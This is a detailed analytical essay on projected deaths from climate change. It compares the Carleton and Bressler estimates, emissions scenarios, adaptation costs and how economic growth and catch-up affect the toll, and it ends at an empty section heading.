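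Adding the WHO's disease deaths to the temperature estimates could count some of them twice. The mortality estimates in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, for example, come from a meta-analysis of deaths from all causes, including infections.

Pottier and colleagues extend the WHO projections to 2100 with a model that tracks the world's population by age and sex. Without climate policy, annual deaths from the five causes rise from 160,000 to almost 340,000 but never exceed 0.5 per cent of all deaths. The number of years of life lost stays roughly constant, and it falls if warming is limited to 2 or 3°C. Across all scenarios, the loss is between 5 and 10 million years of life annually. In a world of about 11 billion people, 10 million years is roughly eight hours per person per year, or four weeks over a lifetime.

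The loss does not grow with the number of deaths, because the people who die are older as the century goes on. Children under five make up 60 per cent of the climate deaths in 2015, but by 2100 half of the deaths are among people over 80. The ages shift because the population ages and because the United Nations projections used in the model assume that the risk of dying in childhood will fall by more than three quarters.

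This result depends heavily on Pottier and colleagues' assumption that climate change raises each age group's ordinary risk of death by a percentage, so anything that lowers children's ordinary risk also lowers their risk from climate change. That is plausible for diarrhoea, which kills far fewer children where there is clean water. But if poor countries fail to develop, child deaths will not fall as projected, and neither will the years of life lost to climate change. The result also depends on how quickly the risk rises with temperature. When they assume that it rises with the square of the warming, the years of life lost increase throughout the century without climate policy.

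Their total is also low because the WHO's figure for heat is only about a sixth of what Bressler and colleagues project for heat and cold together in 2050. The difference between these two figures is larger than the number of deaths the WHO attributes to the other four causes combined.

Floods and wars are harder to include. The WHO considered floods but gave no number of deaths. Halstead reports broad agreement that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty and weak states, but strong disagreement about how important climate will be in future.

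### Lower estimates and more recent work

*Future deaths from non-optimal temperature and cost-effectiveness of stratospheric aerosol injection*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 2°C of warming by 2050 would cause 138,000 extra deaths a year from heat and cold, about a quarter of the 580,000 projected by Bressler and colleagues. Deaths rise in low- and lower-middle-income countries and fall almost as much in richer ones, so according to the post, warming could raise or lower the total.

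Recent trends give some support to this view. The post cites a study of 750 places in 43 countries, where the share of deaths due to cold fell by 0.51 percentage points between 2000–03 and 2016–19, while the share due to heat rose by 0.21 points. But better housing and health care could have reduced cold deaths even without warming, so these figures do not isolate the effect of climate change.

In the comments, the climate researcher Johannes Ackva argues that a low number of heat deaths doesn't show that the indirect effects of warming are small. People may lose their livelihoods or leave their homes long before the heat kills them, and large-scale migration could increase political tensions. The post's author replies that estimates of temperature deaths should in principle include such effects, but doubts that current models capture them correctly.

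*Meteorologically Driven Changes in Future Global Air Quality*, published in July 2026, covers another cause of death, air pollution. It estimates how each degree of warming changes deaths from ozone and fine particles in each country. Warming can make these pollutants more harmful even if emissions don't rise. Some of these deaths may already be counted in the temperature studies, because ozone forms more easily on hot days.

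The increase could also be much larger in some countries than the world average. SEforALL's *Global heat mortality data* gives projections by the Climate Impact Lab, the research group behind the study by Carleton and colleagues. In Burkina Faso and Niger, temperature could cause more than 60 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year by 2050, which is more than malaria causes now. That is about 8 per cent of the world's present death rate. Bressler and colleagues project a smaller increase, 6.2 per cent, for the world at the end of the century on RCP8.5 without rising incomes.

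## The estimate of 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people

The best-known estimate near the top of the published range comes directly from death records. Carleton and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2022) project that very high emissions (RCP8.5) would cause 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, which is about the current death rate from all infectious diseases combined. On a medium-low emissions path (RCP4.5), they project 11.

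| | RCP4.5 | RCP8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming above pre-industrial temperatures | 2.4°C | 4.5°C |
| Extra deaths per 100,000 a year, mean | 11 | 73 |
| Extra deaths per 100,000 a year, median | 4 | 42 |
| Middle 80 per cent of simulations | −36 to 62 | −22 to 197 |
| Deaths and adaptation costs, share of world GDP | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The temperatures come from the Climate Impact Lab's summary of *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*. Less than twice as much warming causes nearly seven times as many deaths, because each additional degree causes more deaths than the one before. The means are well above the medians because a minority of simulations combine strong warming with very deadly heat. The mean gives the expected number of deaths, but the median is a better guide to what will probably happen. In a large minority of the RCP4.5 simulations, warming prevents more deaths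 than it causes.

### From death records to the whole world

The 40 countries in the data are the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, China, Japan and much of Europe, and together they have 38 per cent of the world's population. For each district, Carleton and colleagues had yearly death rates for children under 5, people aged 5 to 64, and people over 64. They compared each district's death rates in hotter and colder years, and removed the effects of anything that affected a whole country in a given year, such as a recession. Since the weather in a particular year is close to random, this comparison is good evidence of how temperature affects death rates.

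The resulting curve is U-shaped. Compared with a day at 20°C, a day that averages 35°C over 24 hours causes 4.7 extra deaths per 100,000 people over 64, and a day at −5°C causes 3.4. About 13 in every 100,000 people of this age die on an ordinary day, so the hot day raises their deaths by more than a third. Both extremes have a much smaller effect on deaths among younger people.

The curve is flatter in places that are rich or used to heat. A 35°C day causes 7.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 older people in the warmest third of districts than in the coldest third, and 5.0 fewer in the richest third than in the poorest. Carleton and colleagues divide the world into 24,378 regions and use these differences to predict each region's curve from its average temperature and income. They estimate that a 35°C day causes 11.7 extra deaths per 100,000 older people in places without death records, compared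 with 7.8 in places with them.

The estimate takes future temperatures from 21 climate models and 12 "surrogate" models, which were added because the 21 include too few cases of unusually strong or weak warming. Each scenario has about 1,000 simulations, which vary both the climate model and the estimated effect of temperature on deaths.

The main results use the income and population projections from SSP3, which Halstead considers too pessimistic about economic growth. Carleton and colleagues chose SSP3 because it matched actual growth in income and population between 2000 and 2018 better than the other pathways. That is a fair reason, but 18 years of data are not enough to establish how fast poor countries will grow over the rest of the century.

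### How growth lowers the toll

Let *M*(*y*, *a*, *w*) be the death rate when people have income *y*, have adapted to climate *a*, and experience weather *w*. 0 denotes the early 21st century and 1 denotes 2100. Carleton and colleagues calculate the toll of climate change under RCP8.5 in three ways.

| What the calculation includes | Formula | Extra deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming only | *M*(0,0,1) − *M*(0,0,0) | 221 |
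| Warming and income growth | *M*(1,0,1) − *M*(1,0,0) | 104 |
| Warming, income growth and adaptation to the new climate | *M*(1,1,1) − *M*(1,0,0) | 73 |

Income growth prevents more than half of the deaths, and adaptation to the local climate prevents another 31 per 100,000. By 2100, a 35°C day would cause 2.4 extra deaths per 100,000 older people worldwide, down from 10.1 in 2015. Rising incomes account for 77 per cent of that fall.

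In July 2026, Climate Impact Lab's *Climate change could cause 430000 more deaths annually by 2050* emphasised that air conditioning, one of the protections that higher incomes buy, also needs a reliable electricity supply.

The number of deaths from warming therefore depends on economic growth. Anyone who weighs a doubling of income against 73 deaths per 100,000 is already assuming that growth will lower the toll from 221. Without that growth, incomes would not double and more people would die.

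In these formulas, the 73 is the difference between 2100 with warming and 2100 without it, at the same incomes. A comparison with today would be *M*(1,1,1) − *M*(0,0,0), which should be lower because higher incomes also protect people from the heat and cold that already kill them.

The evidence for the income effect is weaker than the evidence for the U-shaped curve. It comes from comparing richer places with poorer ones, as in the study by Bressler and colleagues, and the effect is not statistically significant for people over 64. Carleton and colleagues call it an association. Adding the quality of institutions, the number of doctors and levels of education barely changed their results. However, they also imposed a sensible rule that higher income can never make people more sensitive to temperature, so their projections could not have shown that effect.

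### If growth failed

Carleton and colleagues do not report a death toll for a world that adapts to its new climate without getting richer. If adaptation still prevented 31 deaths per 100,000, the toll would be 190 per 100,000. If it prevented about 30 per cent of the extra deaths, as it does with economic growth, the toll would be 155. These figures are 20 to 25 per cent of today's death rate, at least twice the top of the published range. If the risk of death rose by that proportion at every age, people would lose roughly two years of life and have no rise in income to compensate.

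A stagnant world would probably not burn enough fuel to follow RCP8.5, though. Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026), in *Human Health*, apply the same model to a more likely path, in which warming reaches 2.1°C in 2050 and about 3°C in 2100. They take incomes and population from SSP2. They project 10.7 extra deaths per 100,000 in 2050 without income growth, which is about 1.4 per cent of today's death rate, and 1.4 extra deaths per 100,000 with income growth.

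They conclude that there would be about seven times as many deaths without growth, but their totals do not fit the figure of 1.4 per 100,000. They project 391,000 extra deaths a year in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 39,000 in richer ones. Those 430,000 deaths are about 4.7 per 100,000 in a population of a little over nine billion. If that rate is correct and growth prevents about 9 deaths per 100,000, as they estimate, the toll without growth would be about 14 per 100,000, or three times as high. Either way, growth prevents most of the deaths.

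Warming could cause part of the failure by slowing growth. When Carleton and colleagues allowed for this, using an earlier estimate of how heat affects economies, their estimate of the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide changed only slightly.

### Where deaths rise and fall

The world average combines large increases in hot, poor places with large decreases in cold ones. These are the projections for 2100 on RCP8.5, in extra deaths per 100,000 people:

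| | Warming only | With income growth | With income growth and adaptation | Cost of adaptation, in equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 221 | 104 | 73 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 589 | 427 | 322 | 54 |
| Bangladesh | 383 | 293 | 214 | 35 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 233 | 155 | 121 | 11 |
| India | 334 | 86 | 61 | 2 |
| China | 112 | 30 | 1 | 18 |
| United States | 15 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Europe | −14 | −21 | −96 | 91 |

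Income growth prevents about three quarters of the deaths in India, but only about a third in sub-Saharan Africa and just over a quarter in Pakistan. Growth therefore gives less protection to the places with the highest tolls, at least under SSP3. Death rates rise by 107 per 100,000 in low-income countries and fall by 25 in high-income ones. In Accra, Ghana, the increase is about 140 per 100,000, or 17 per cent of the city's current death rate. Berlin's death rate falls by 15 per cent because its winters become milder.

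Rich countries also bear costs, because they spend more on protection. Worland (2020), in *Climate Change Could Cause More Annual Deaths Than Infectious Disease by 2100*, quotes Solomon Hsiang, who co-wrote the study, on how poorer countries differ: "In poorer, hotter locations, people will die."

The pattern is already visible in the projections for 2050. Grover-Kopec and colleagues expect 9,400 extra deaths a year in Faisalabad, Pakistan, and 600 in Phoenix, in the United States, though both cities are hot. They are also much surer that deaths will increase in the worst-affected countries than in the world as a whole, and put the chance of avoiding an increase in those countries below 10 per cent.

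Older people account for much of the change in both directions. In SSP3, the share of the world's population over 64 doubles from 8 to 16 per cent between 2015 and 2100, which raises the number of deaths even if each older person's risk stays the same.

### What adaptation costs

Nobody has a complete list of the ways people protect themselves from heat, so Carleton and colleagues infer the cost of this protection from people's choices. They compare Houston and Seattle, two rich American cities with very different climates. A 30°C day raises the death rate of older people about 15 times as much in Seattle as in Houston. All of Houston has air conditioning, compared with 27 per cent of Seattle.

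People in Seattle could buy the same machines. But Houston has about 26 days a year that average 30°C or more, while Seattle has about one every 50 years. Carleton and colleagues conclude that people in Seattle mostly go without because the protection would cost more than it is worth to them.

As a city warms, its people buy more protection until the cost of a little more equals the value of the lives it would save. Comparing warmer and cooler places shows how many lives each small increase in protection saves. Adding up the costs of these increases from today's climate to that of 2100 gives the total cost of protection.

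Worldwide, this cost is equivalent to 12 deaths per 100,000 a year. Adding it to the 73 actual deaths gives the 85 that news reports often quote. Adaptation prevents 31 deaths per 100,000, so its benefit is well over twice its cost.

The method works only if people are well informed and can buy any protection that is worth its price. A family in Niamey may have no air conditioner because it has no electricity or cannot borrow the money, even though one would be worth far more to them than it costs. The method would wrongly imply that the air conditioner was not worth buying.

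The regional results also look odd given the assumption that people adapt only when it is worth the money. In Europe, adaptation prevents 75 deaths per 100,000 people but costs the equivalent of 91 deaths, and in the United States it prevents 2 but costs the equivalent of 10. The split between deaths and costs is therefore less reliable than the number of deaths itself.

### Why the estimate is higher than that of Bressler and colleagues

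Bressler and colleagues project that RCP8.5 would raise the death rate by 4.2 per cent, which Halstead calculates is about 5 million deaths a year. Carleton and colleagues' estimate of 73 per 100,000 is a little under twice as high, at about 9 million deaths. Both studies use SSP3, which has a population of about 12.6 billion in 2100. The two projections are nearly the same for RCP4.5, with Carleton and colleagues projecting about 1.4 million deaths and Bressler and colleagues 1 million.

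The gap looks several times larger when people compare the 73 extra deaths per 100,000 with the popular figure of "about 2 per cent", which is for a much cooler world.

Much of the gap on RCP8.5 comes from using the mean rather than the median. The median of 42 per 100,000 amounts to about 5.3 million deaths, close to Halstead's 5 million. The uncertainty range in the estimate by Bressler and colleagues is nearly symmetrical, so its mean and median should be almost the same.

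Several other differences probably matter too. Carleton and colleagues report the toll in 2100, while Bressler and colleagues average over 2080–2099, when warming under RCP8.5 is lower. Carleton and colleagues also use yearly death rates, which include deaths that occur more than three weeks after a hot day, and they estimate the response of older people separately.

The studies' estimates differ much more for a world without income growth or adaptation. In that world, the 221 deaths per 100,000 from Carleton and colleagues would be about 28 million a year, while the 6.2 per cent rise from Bressler and colleagues would be about 7 million. So compared with Bressler and colleagues, Carleton and colleagues find that heat is far more dangerous to poor people and that rising incomes protect them far more. If Carleton and colleagues are right, the number of deaths from warming depends much more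 on catch-up growth than Bressler and colleagues' results suggest.

### The figure of 1.5 million deaths a year

The Climate Impact Lab said in an undated release that climate change will kill an extra 1.5 million people a year by 2100 if past emissions trends continue, even after adaptation. This is a sixth of the 9 million deaths implied by the estimate of 73 per 100,000. Using the median instead of the mean does not eliminate the difference.

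The release almost certainly describes an earlier draft. It gives the total cost as 3.7 per cent of world GDP and the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide as $39. Carleton and colleagues first posted the study in August 2018, and by August 2020 Worland was reporting 85 deaths per 100,000 and $37 a tonne, which match the final version. Adaptation makes up about two thirds of the damage in the release, but only 12 of the 85 deaths or equivalent deaths in the final version.

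The 1.5 million figure is therefore not a later correction of the estimate of 73. It happens to be close to the 1.4 million that the final study implies for RCP4.5, but the release presents it as the result of continued high emissions.

### Humidity and missing death records

Sweat cools the body less in humid air, so a humid 35°C day is more dangerous than a dry one. Carleton and colleagues leave humidity out because detailed historical records do not exist and projections are very uncertain. Their results probably include part of its effect, since humidity and temperature tend to change together in any one place. But places with the same temperature can differ greatly in humidity, which could distort comparisons between hot and cool regions or between rich and poor ones.

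A larger concern is that some places could become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. ThePrint reports that scientists fear parts of the world are nearing this limit. The limit would not show up in past death records if people have not yet crossed it. Carleton and colleagues found that changing their assumptions about temperatures beyond those in their data made little difference, but these tests did not cover extreme humidity.

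The lack of death records from hot, poor countries is probably more important. None of the 40 countries is in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, where the projected increases are among the largest. Better records are still scarce. A report by World Weather Attribution, which studies the role of climate change in extreme weather, found no comparable data on heat deaths in many poorer countries, according to Down To Earth's *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025, hitting poorest hardest*.

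Carleton and colleagues checked their predictions against data from India, which is hot and poor but does not record deaths by age in the form they needed. Their model predicted fewer deaths from warming than the Indian data implied. The check is rough because the Indian records end in 2001 and miss many deaths, but it suggests the toll in similar countries could be higher than projected.

Other omissions could make the estimate too high. People may move from hot regions to cooler ones, although borders and the cost of moving will stop many. Inventors may also develop cheaper ways to keep people cool. The projections include the kind of technical progress that has accompanied rising incomes in the past, but not a special effort to make cooling cheaper. With a frozen frontier, some of that progress would not happen, and poorer countries would have to protect people with existing methods.

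## Rapid growth with high emissions, and slow growth with high emissions

The highest projected death tolls cited so far combine the temperatures of RCP8.5 with the incomes of SSP3. But the emissions in RCP8.5 come from a much richer world, SSP5. If governments add no new climate policies, SSP3's slow-growing economy leads to roughly RCP7.0, which is also a hot future.

| In 2100 | SSP5 with RCP8.5 | SSP3 with RCP7.0 |
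|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.4 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Average income, 2005 dollars | $139,000 | about $22,000 |
| Average income compared with 2020 | 10.4 times | about 1.7 times |
| Income in the poorest regions | over $100,000 | below the $22,000 average |
| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 | 7,600 billion tonnes | 5,140 billion tonnes |
| Warming above pre-industrial temperatures | 4.7°C | 3.7°C |

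The incomes come from Lomborg's *Welfare in the 21st century*, except for the $100,000 in every region, which is Halstead's figure. All the incomes are before any damage from climate change. Lomborg reports that average income in 2100 across the five pathways ranges from 2.27 times its 2010 level (SSP3) to 14.26 times (SSP5), which puts the SSP3 average at about $22,000. The temperatures come from Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), which ran both emissions paths through the same simple climate model. The 4.4°C usually quoted for RCP8.5 is lower than the temperature given here mainly because it is an average for 2081–2100.

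Average income grows by about 3 per cent a year in SSP5 and 0.9 per cent in SSP3. According to Lomborg, Africans in SSP5 are 30 times richer in 2100 than in 2020, which requires growth of 4.3 per cent a year, much faster than the SSP5 average. Halstead lists 29 countries, each with millions of people, that are still close to subsistence after 70 years of little growth, and thinks every pathway except SSP3 and SSP4 projects faster growth in Africa than its history warrants.

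A 2024 update of the pathways lowered projected income per person in 2100 by 10 to 25 per cent in most of them but hardly changed it in SSP3, according to Hausfather. A cut of that size would lower SSP5's average to between $104,000 and $125,000, so some of its regions may no longer reach $100,000.

### Why very high emissions need a rich world

A year's emissions are the product of three quantities:

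emissions = people × income per person × emissions per dollar

In SSP5 with RCP8.5, the world emits about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 from an economy of $1,034 trillion, or roughly 120 grams per dollar. SSP3's economy is about $280 trillion, so it would have to emit 450 grams per dollar to reach the same total. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the world emitted about 350 grams per dollar from fossil fuels, and the figure was falling. A slow-growing world could therefore follow RCP8.5 only if it emitted more per dollar of output than it does now.

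Past forecasting errors also show how closely emissions follow growth. Halstead cites a study that found that the standard scenarios overestimated emissions between 2005 and 2017, largely because they overestimated growth in income per person.

It is also hard to reach RCP8.5 under SSP5. In that scenario, people are rich and inventive but make little progress on clean energy and burn enormous amounts of coal. Halstead finds this hard to believe, because countries tend to move away from coal as they get richer and can afford to protect the environment. The models behind such scenarios assumed that coal would get cheaper as people mined more of it, which has not happened. One leading model assumed that coal plants would cost a third as much to build as solar for the next thirty years, when solar was already cheaper. *Good news on climate change*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds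 that the scenario burns 2.2 trillion tonnes of carbon by 2100, while one estimate puts all recoverable fossil fuels below 1.6 trillion. Other estimates go as high as 3 trillion, so there may be enough fuel, but the scenario also requires enough demand for it.

### Why studies pair RCP8.5 with SSP3

Full climate models take a lot of computing time, so modellers simulate only a few emissions paths and leave other researchers to choose the population and incomes. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, say the climate results are meant to be used with many socioeconomic pathways. A researcher who wants to know how a very hot climate would affect vulnerable people can therefore combine temperatures from RCP8.5 with the population and incomes from SSP3.

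Halstead defends pairing SSP3 with RCP8.5 as a test of SSP3 with unusually strong warming, of about 4.4°C. That is a good reason to study the pairing, but it makes the resulting death toll that of an unlucky case, with odds of around 1 in 20, rather than the expected toll of a slow-growing world. The mean of 73 deaths per 100,000 from Carleton and colleagues is also too high for this purpose, because it includes simulations in which RCP8.5 itself causes unusually strong warming, beyond the 4.4°C that is already unlikely under SSP3. A figure closer to their median of 42 fits Halstead's reading better.

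The choice of incomes can matter more than a degree of warming. Take an invented country whose hottest month averages 30°C and whose coldest averages 20°C, and suppose that it warms as much as the world does. The formulas of Bressler and colleagues give these changes in its death rate:

| Warming of the world by 2100 | Income per person | Change in the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7°C | $100,000 | almost none |
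| 4.7°C | $10,000 | +10% |
| 3.7°C | $10,000 | +7% |

At an income of $100,000, the remaining heat deaths roughly equal the cold deaths that warming prevents. This estimate applies the formula to incomes well above those of most countries in the data. The size of the income effect is also uncertain, but it is fairly clear that higher incomes reduce heat deaths.

### Richer and warmer, or poorer and cooler

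If growth protects people this well, they might be better off with more of it even if it brings extra warming. In *Is a Richer-But-Warmer World Better Than Poorer-But-Cooler Worlds?*, Goklany (2007) asked whether this is so, and for how long the richer world would remain better off. Goklany used the "Fast Track" assessment, a set of 2004 studies that projected the effects of climate change under older scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The richest and warmest of these scenarios is A1FI, and the poorest is A2.

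According to a press release from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that published some of Goklany's work, health and environmental quality will be better in the richer, warmer world. A post on MasterResource ranks welfare highest in A1FI and lowest in A2 in both 2100 and 2200, and reports that it rises over time in every scenario.

The argument does not depend on low damages. A 2009 post for the Cato Institute assumes that warming in A1FI, the warmest scenario, costs the equivalent of 35.2 per cent of GDP in 2200. This is the 95th percentile estimate from the Stern Review, a British government report that favoured strong climate policy, and it includes harm to health and the risk of catastrophe. Even with that loss, income is higher in A1FI than in the cooler scenarios, for both developing and industrialised countries. A world that loses 35.2 per cent of its income keeps 64.8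 per cent, so it stays richer than an undamaged world if it starts out more than 1.54 times as rich.

Writers outside Cato also discussed the argument. Jim Manzi said that anyone who thinks carbon-heavy growth threatens the poor should have a response to it, and Clarke (2009) then set out to give one in *Is Climate Change the Biggest Problem For the Developing World?*

Lomborg makes a similar comparison with the newer pathways, using SSP1 as the cooler world.

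| In 2100 | SSP1 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | 3.24°C | 4.86°C |
| World income before damage, compared with 2020 | 6 times | 10.4 times |
| Loss from climate change | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| World income after damage | 5.9 times | 9.8 times |
| Loss in Africa | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| African income after damage | 19 times | 30 times |

Africa loses more than twice as large a share of its income in the hotter world as in the cooler one, but still ends up over 50 per cent richer. On the logarithmic scale, raising the income multiple from 19 to 30 adds 0.46 to welfare, while a 10 per cent rise in the risk of death would subtract about 0.1.

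Lomborg also estimates that SSP5 would prevent 3.3 million more deaths than SSP1 in 2100, or 4 per cent of all deaths, and more than 80 million over the century. The average person's income is $58,000 higher in SSP5. If people spend a tenth of that on health, the world spends an extra $43 trillion, and Lomborg assumes that each $13 million prevents one death. But this calculation uses the income gap before climate damage and does not subtract the deaths from an extra 1.6°C of warming, so the net benefit is smaller.

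### What the comparison leaves out

Critics can say that a loss of 5.7 per cent at almost 5°C is too low. Lomborg based this estimate on a survey of published damage estimates and added a quarter for omissions. Halstead considers a loss of about 5 per cent at 4°C the most credible figure, but accepts that the models behind it leave out tipping points and do not explicitly include effects on growth. Some studies that estimate damage from the weather's effect on national economies find losses of around 25 per cent at that temperature, though economists dispute them. Higher losses would narrow the gap between SSP5 and SSP1, but warming would have to destroy about 44 per cent of SSP5's average income to bring it down to SSP1's.

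A more serious objection to using Lomborg's comparison to assess catch-up is that both scenarios depend on new technology. SSP5 assumes rapid innovation. SSP1 also needs a good deal of it, because its average income of $81,000 is, as Lomborg notes, slightly above that of the United States today, and the whole world cannot become richer than today's leading economies by copying them. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that people would be better off if the technological frontier stopped advancing. Of the incomes discussed here, only SSP3's $22,000 is clearly within reach of existing technology.

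Goklany and Lomborg also leave out a third possibility, a world with high incomes and less warming. Halstead points out that SSP5's rapid growth could occur with modest emissions if governments adopted strict enough policies. SSP1 grows more slowly than SSP5 because its people value material consumption less, not because they cut emissions. Lomborg's version of SSP1, which reaches 3.24°C of warming, also lacks strong climate policy, so the choice between the two scenarios is not a choice between climate policy and growth.

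Lomborg would answer that such policies cost too much. In *Welfare in the 21st century*, the best policy is a carbon tax that lowers warming in 2100 from 4.1°C to 3.75°C, along with more research on clean energy. Holding warming to 2°C would cost the world more than $250 trillion, or 5.4 per cent of all future GDP. But taking 5.4 per cent off SSP5's income would still leave it at about 9.8 times today's. Even at Lomborg's estimate of the cost, a rich world could be much cooler and remain much richer than SSP1, the "sustainable" one, though this doesn't show whether the cost is worth paying.

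Nor does being poorer reliably make the world cooler. SSP3 has little more than a quarter of SSP1's income per person and is warmer.

### Where RCP8.5 stands now

Every six or seven years, climate modelling groups agree on a new set of emissions scenarios, which the IPCC then uses in its reports. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe the latest set, for the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7). They judge that the emissions of SSP5 with RCP8.5 "have become implausible", because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown too slowly to match the scenario.

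The new top scenario is simply called High. It assumes that governments abandon existing climate policies and that clean energy stops getting cheaper so quickly. The team wanted emissions "as high as plausible", and does not present the result as a forecast. These are Hausfather's figures for the published versions:

| | Pathway | Emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5 to 95 per cent range) |
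|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1 to 4.0) |
| Medium (2025 policies continue) | SSP2 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |

So the official high-emissions future now has slow growth. The modelling teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 could produce similar emissions at this lower level, and they chose SSP3 because its people would find it harder to adapt. SSP3's economy would need to emit only about 200 grams per dollar, well below today's figure, to reach the 55 billion tonnes that High emits in 2100. SSP5 became the basis for High-to-Low, in which a rich world cuts its emissions after mid-century and reaches net zero by 2100. This is close to the rich and cool option that Goklany and Lomborg leave out, although 2.8°C of warming is still high.

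In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026) interprets the change as a rejection of SSP3 with RCP7.0 as well. Van Vuuren and colleagues use the word "implausible" only for SSP5 with RCP8.5. Pielke's interpretation is still reasonable in practice, because the High scenario has only three quarters of the emissions of SSP3 with RCP7.0, and no scenario in the new set is as warm by 2100.

Only part of the fall from 4.7°C to 3.3°C reflects real progress. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5 was always a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. It required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, with some of the coal turned into car fuel once the oil ran out. Many people wrongly took it for the likely result of doing nothing. They estimate that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and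 a continuation of current policies. They also warn that the High scenario warms the world about as much by 2150 as RCP8.5 would have by 2100.

Halstead's defence of the old pairing still holds, but less strongly. In the High scenario, 4.4°C is the top of the range, so SSP3 at that temperature is still about a 1 in 20 outcome. But reaching it now requires both the highest emissions that modellers consider plausible and an unlucky response from the climate.

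Warming of 3.3°C is a better guide to the expected toll in a poor, hot world. Linear interpolation between the published results gives a rise in the death rate of about 2.7 per cent using Bressler and colleagues, and a toll of 38 deaths per 100,000 using Carleton and colleagues. Both are probably a little high, because the harm accelerates with temperature. Thirty-eight deaths per 100,000 would be about 3 per cent of all deaths in 2100, a loss of 0.01 to 0.03 on the logarithmic scale. SSP3's weak growth in average income adds about 0.5. The average person is therefore better off than today even in the slow-growing future, unless warming also destroys most of the growth, but people in a country that gets none of that growth are not.

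## Catch-up with no new technology

Most of the income projections so far allow for new inventions. That is reasonable, because income per person in the United States, the usual stand-in for the technological frontier, has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years (Liu and McKibbin, 2025, *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*). But growth at the frontier may not last, because new ideas come from people and the world's population will probably start to shrink in the 2080s. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study suggesting that economic growth could end entirely if the population keeps falling.

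A frozen frontier is a deliberately harsh assumption, since it removes growth from new inventions altogether.

### What can still grow

"No new technology" can mean that nobody invents anything but existing methods still spread, so a clinic in Chad can start using vaccines that are common in France. It can also mean that both invention and adoption stop, so poor countries could grow only by building more of what they already have and keeping children in school longer.

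Economists separate these sources of growth by splitting income per worker into three parts:

income per worker = productivity × (capital ÷ output)^(*α*/(1 − *α*)) × skills

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Productivity is whatever capital and skills do not explain, so it includes good government and well-run firms as well as technology.

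Suppose a hypothetical country has a tenth of the frontier's income, half its capital per unit of output and half its skills. Closing the gap in capital multiplies income by the square root of 2, and closing the gap in skills doubles it. Together they raise the country's income from 10 to 28 per cent of the frontier's. The rest of the gap is due to productivity, and it can close only if the country adopts better methods or runs itself better.

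In *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, Verma (2024) measured how much each part has contributed in practice. The table shows changes in the logarithm of the income ratio between a country richer than 90 per cent of countries and one richer than only 10 per cent. Negative numbers mean the gap narrowed.

| | Outside sub-Saharan Africa, 1980–2000 | Outside sub-Saharan Africa, 2000–2019 | All countries, 1980–2000 | All countries, 2000–2019 |
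|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +0.39 | −0.25 | +0.71 | −0.22 |
| Physical capital | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Skills | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Total (rounded) | +0.08 | −0.54 | +0.54 | −0.27 |

Outside sub-Saharan Africa, capital and skills together narrowed the gap by about 0.6 log points over the whole period, enough to raise a poor country's relative income by 80 per cent. These countries could therefore keep catching up for some time even if they stopped adopting new technology. When sub-Saharan countries are included, they make up most of the poorest group, and the contribution of capital and skills falls to about 0.2 log points, or 23 per cent, so the poorest countries would gain little without better methods or better government.

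Better government requires no new technology, but it spreads less easily than a vaccine. Liu and McKibbin cite a review concluding that, outside a few Asian countries, most economic progress in the developing world has come from removing inefficiencies, especially in political institutions.

### How fast a gap closes

The standard formula for convergence assumes that the gap between the logarithms of two incomes shrinks by a fixed share each year. If a country starts at a fraction *r*₀ of frontier income and closes a share *b* of the gap each year, then after *T* years its fraction is

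*r* = *r*₀^((1 − *b*)^*T*)

For a country that starts at one tenth of the frontier, this gives the following results after 75 years:

| Share of the gap closed each year | Income compared with the frontier | Average growth a year, frozen frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 34% | 1.6% |
| 1.5% | 48% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 60% | 2.4% |

The country grows fastest at the beginning, when it has the most to copy. If it closes the income gap with richer countries at 2 per cent a year, its economy grows by almost 5 per cent a year at first and about 1 per cent a year by the end.

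The formula assumes that every country's income will eventually reach the same level. Liu and McKibbin find no good evidence for this worldwide, although it seems to hold within some groups, such as the rich countries of the OECD. A country with corrupt courts and unreliable electricity may level off at a much lower income.

However, past rates of convergence may understate how fast poorer countries would catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. Liu and McKibbin report that since 1960, income per person has roughly quadrupled in high-income countries and risen to about 4.5 times its starting level in lower-middle-income countries. By the formula, the poorer group has hardly caught up, yet it grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, partly by adopting new methods almost as fast as richer countries developed them. If the frontier had stood still, the same growth would have closed much of the gap.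 But some of that growth depended on new inventions, such as the mobile phone, and on richer countries buying more each year.

### The world average in 2100

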